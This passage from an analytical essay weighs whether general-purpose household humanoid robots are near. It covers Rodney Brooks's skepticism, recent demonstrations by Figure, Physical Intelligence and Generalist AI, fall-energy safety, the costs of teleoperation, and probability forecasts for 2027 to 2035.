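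Brooks has an interest in the outcome, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He says investors have asked him why he bothers with wheels. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has the opposite interest, since his company sells chips to robot developers. In March 2025 Huang called general-purpose humanoids a "few-years-away problem", while Brooks expects the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

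### What the developers have shown since

Figure partly conceded the point about touch within weeks. Its next robot, announced in October 2025, had fingertip sensors that the company said could detect a weight of three grams. In January 2026 Figure released a video of this robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human control. Figure also showed the robot using touch to pick out single pills. Figure chose and filmed these demonstrations itself, so they provide little evidence of how often the robot fails.

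A result from the American company Physical Intelligence is more informative because someone outside the company had set the tasks. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of chores that any eight-year-old can do. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that two-armed robots with simple grippers, guided by cameras, could do several of them, including turning a key and washing a greasy pan. The robots succeeded in about 52% of attempts. They couldn't turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because the gripper was too wide to fit inside.

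Cameras were enough for some tasks that seem to need touch, which counts against the strongest reading of Brooks's argument. But a robot that did ten chores a day at that success rate would fail at about five of them. Even at 95%, it would complete all ten on only about 60% of days (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The robots had also practised each task separately, whereas a general-purpose machine would have to do many chores it had not practised.

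More data also seems to help. The start-up Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of recordings of robots and people handling objects, and that its models improved predictably as they trained on more. If that holds, spending on more data can supply part of the missing skill. Yet a child awake 12 hours a day has only about 35,000 hours of waking experience by the age of eight. The company already had nearly eight times as much recorded experience without a robot that could match the child, which suggests that the recordings lack something important or that the training method uses them inefficiently.

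All these tests date from late 2025 and early 2026. Robots keep learning from new data and the field changes a lot in a year, so the tests probably understate what the best robots can do now.

### Falls, prices and people in headsets

A robot with good hands would still have to be safe. Most walking robots keep their balance with powerful motors, and Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size one. He points out that a robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much. It also falls twice as far, so it falls with about sixteen times the energy, and the danger is greater than his figure of eight suggests.

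Developers can reduce that energy. NEO is about as tall as an adult but weighs only around 30 kilograms and has a soft covering. In a comment under Brooks's essay, someone who appears to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid for warehouses, called a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely work beside people "conservative". But that plan was for industrial sites, where staff are trained and there are no young children.

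Showing that a household robot is safe will also take time. To be 95% confident that it causes fewer than one serious injury in 10,000 robot-years, a company would need about 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury. Thirty thousand robots could accumulate that in a year, but putting that many into homes before knowing that they are safe would be reckless.

Price is probably not what limits household robots. In Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks doubts that robot bodies will become exponentially cheaper as chips did, and suggests that their price might fall fourfold at most. But a $20,000 robot that lasted five years would cost about $11 a day before repairs, and many households would pay that if it did the housework.

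Investors' money can hide the real obstacle for a while by paying for remote operators. If a robot works three hours a day and an operator costs $15 an hour, constant remote control costs about $16,400 a year, far more than the $5,988 that a customer pays at $499 a month. If the robot needs an operator only a fifth of the time, the cost falls to about $3,300. A company could use its funding to cover the early losses while its robots gathered data and improved. Customers would have clean kitchens in the meantime, and anyone who looked only at the kitchens would greatly overestimate what the robot could do on its own.

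### A verdict on the household robot

The main obstacle is getting robots to handle unfamiliar objects reliably without help. This seems to be mainly a lack of knowledge about which sensors a hand needs, how to record their readings and how to learn from the recordings. Money pays for research into these questions and for the data. A research group at MIT, for example, has built a glove with a robot hand mounted beside the wearer's own, so that the robot's touch sensors record what happens as a person works. Brooks thinks the companies would get closer to their goal by giving a fifth of their training money to university researchers than by spending all of it as they do now. His criticism of their approach doesn't imply that the problem can't be solved.

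| Capability | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen chores, unaided, in unfamiliar homes, at 80% success | 25–50% | 65–85% | 90% or more |
| The general-purpose test described above | 1–4% | 10–30% | 45–75% |

Musk has set the end of 2027 as the date for selling Optimus to the public. Tesla might well meet that date with a robot that does far less than the test requires. Driverless cars are the closest precedent, since they arrived years late, in selected places and with remote staff to help them. Homes are harder than roads in some ways, because they have no standard layout and the robot must touch things that a car only has to avoid. But a slow robot can stop safely more often than a car can, which is why the later ranges aren't lower.

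The most useful new evidence would be a record from customers' homes of the share of working time under remote control, the success rate for each chore and every injury. If 1X or a rival published such a record in 2027, with operators involved less than 10% of the time across dozens of chores, the estimate for 2030 should roughly double. If remote operators were still doing most of the work at the end of 2027, the estimate should fall below 10%. A robot that could reliably find and remove a named object from a full bag without seeing inside would be good evidence of progress on touch.

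Someone who thinks language models have shown how far data alone can go might give the general-purpose robot a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, while someone who fully accepts Brooks's argument would put the chance near zero. An automated researcher that could work independently by 2028 could help design better hands and better training, so a reader who expects one by then should also expect household robots sooner. Factories would still need time to build the hands, and families would need time to try out the robots.
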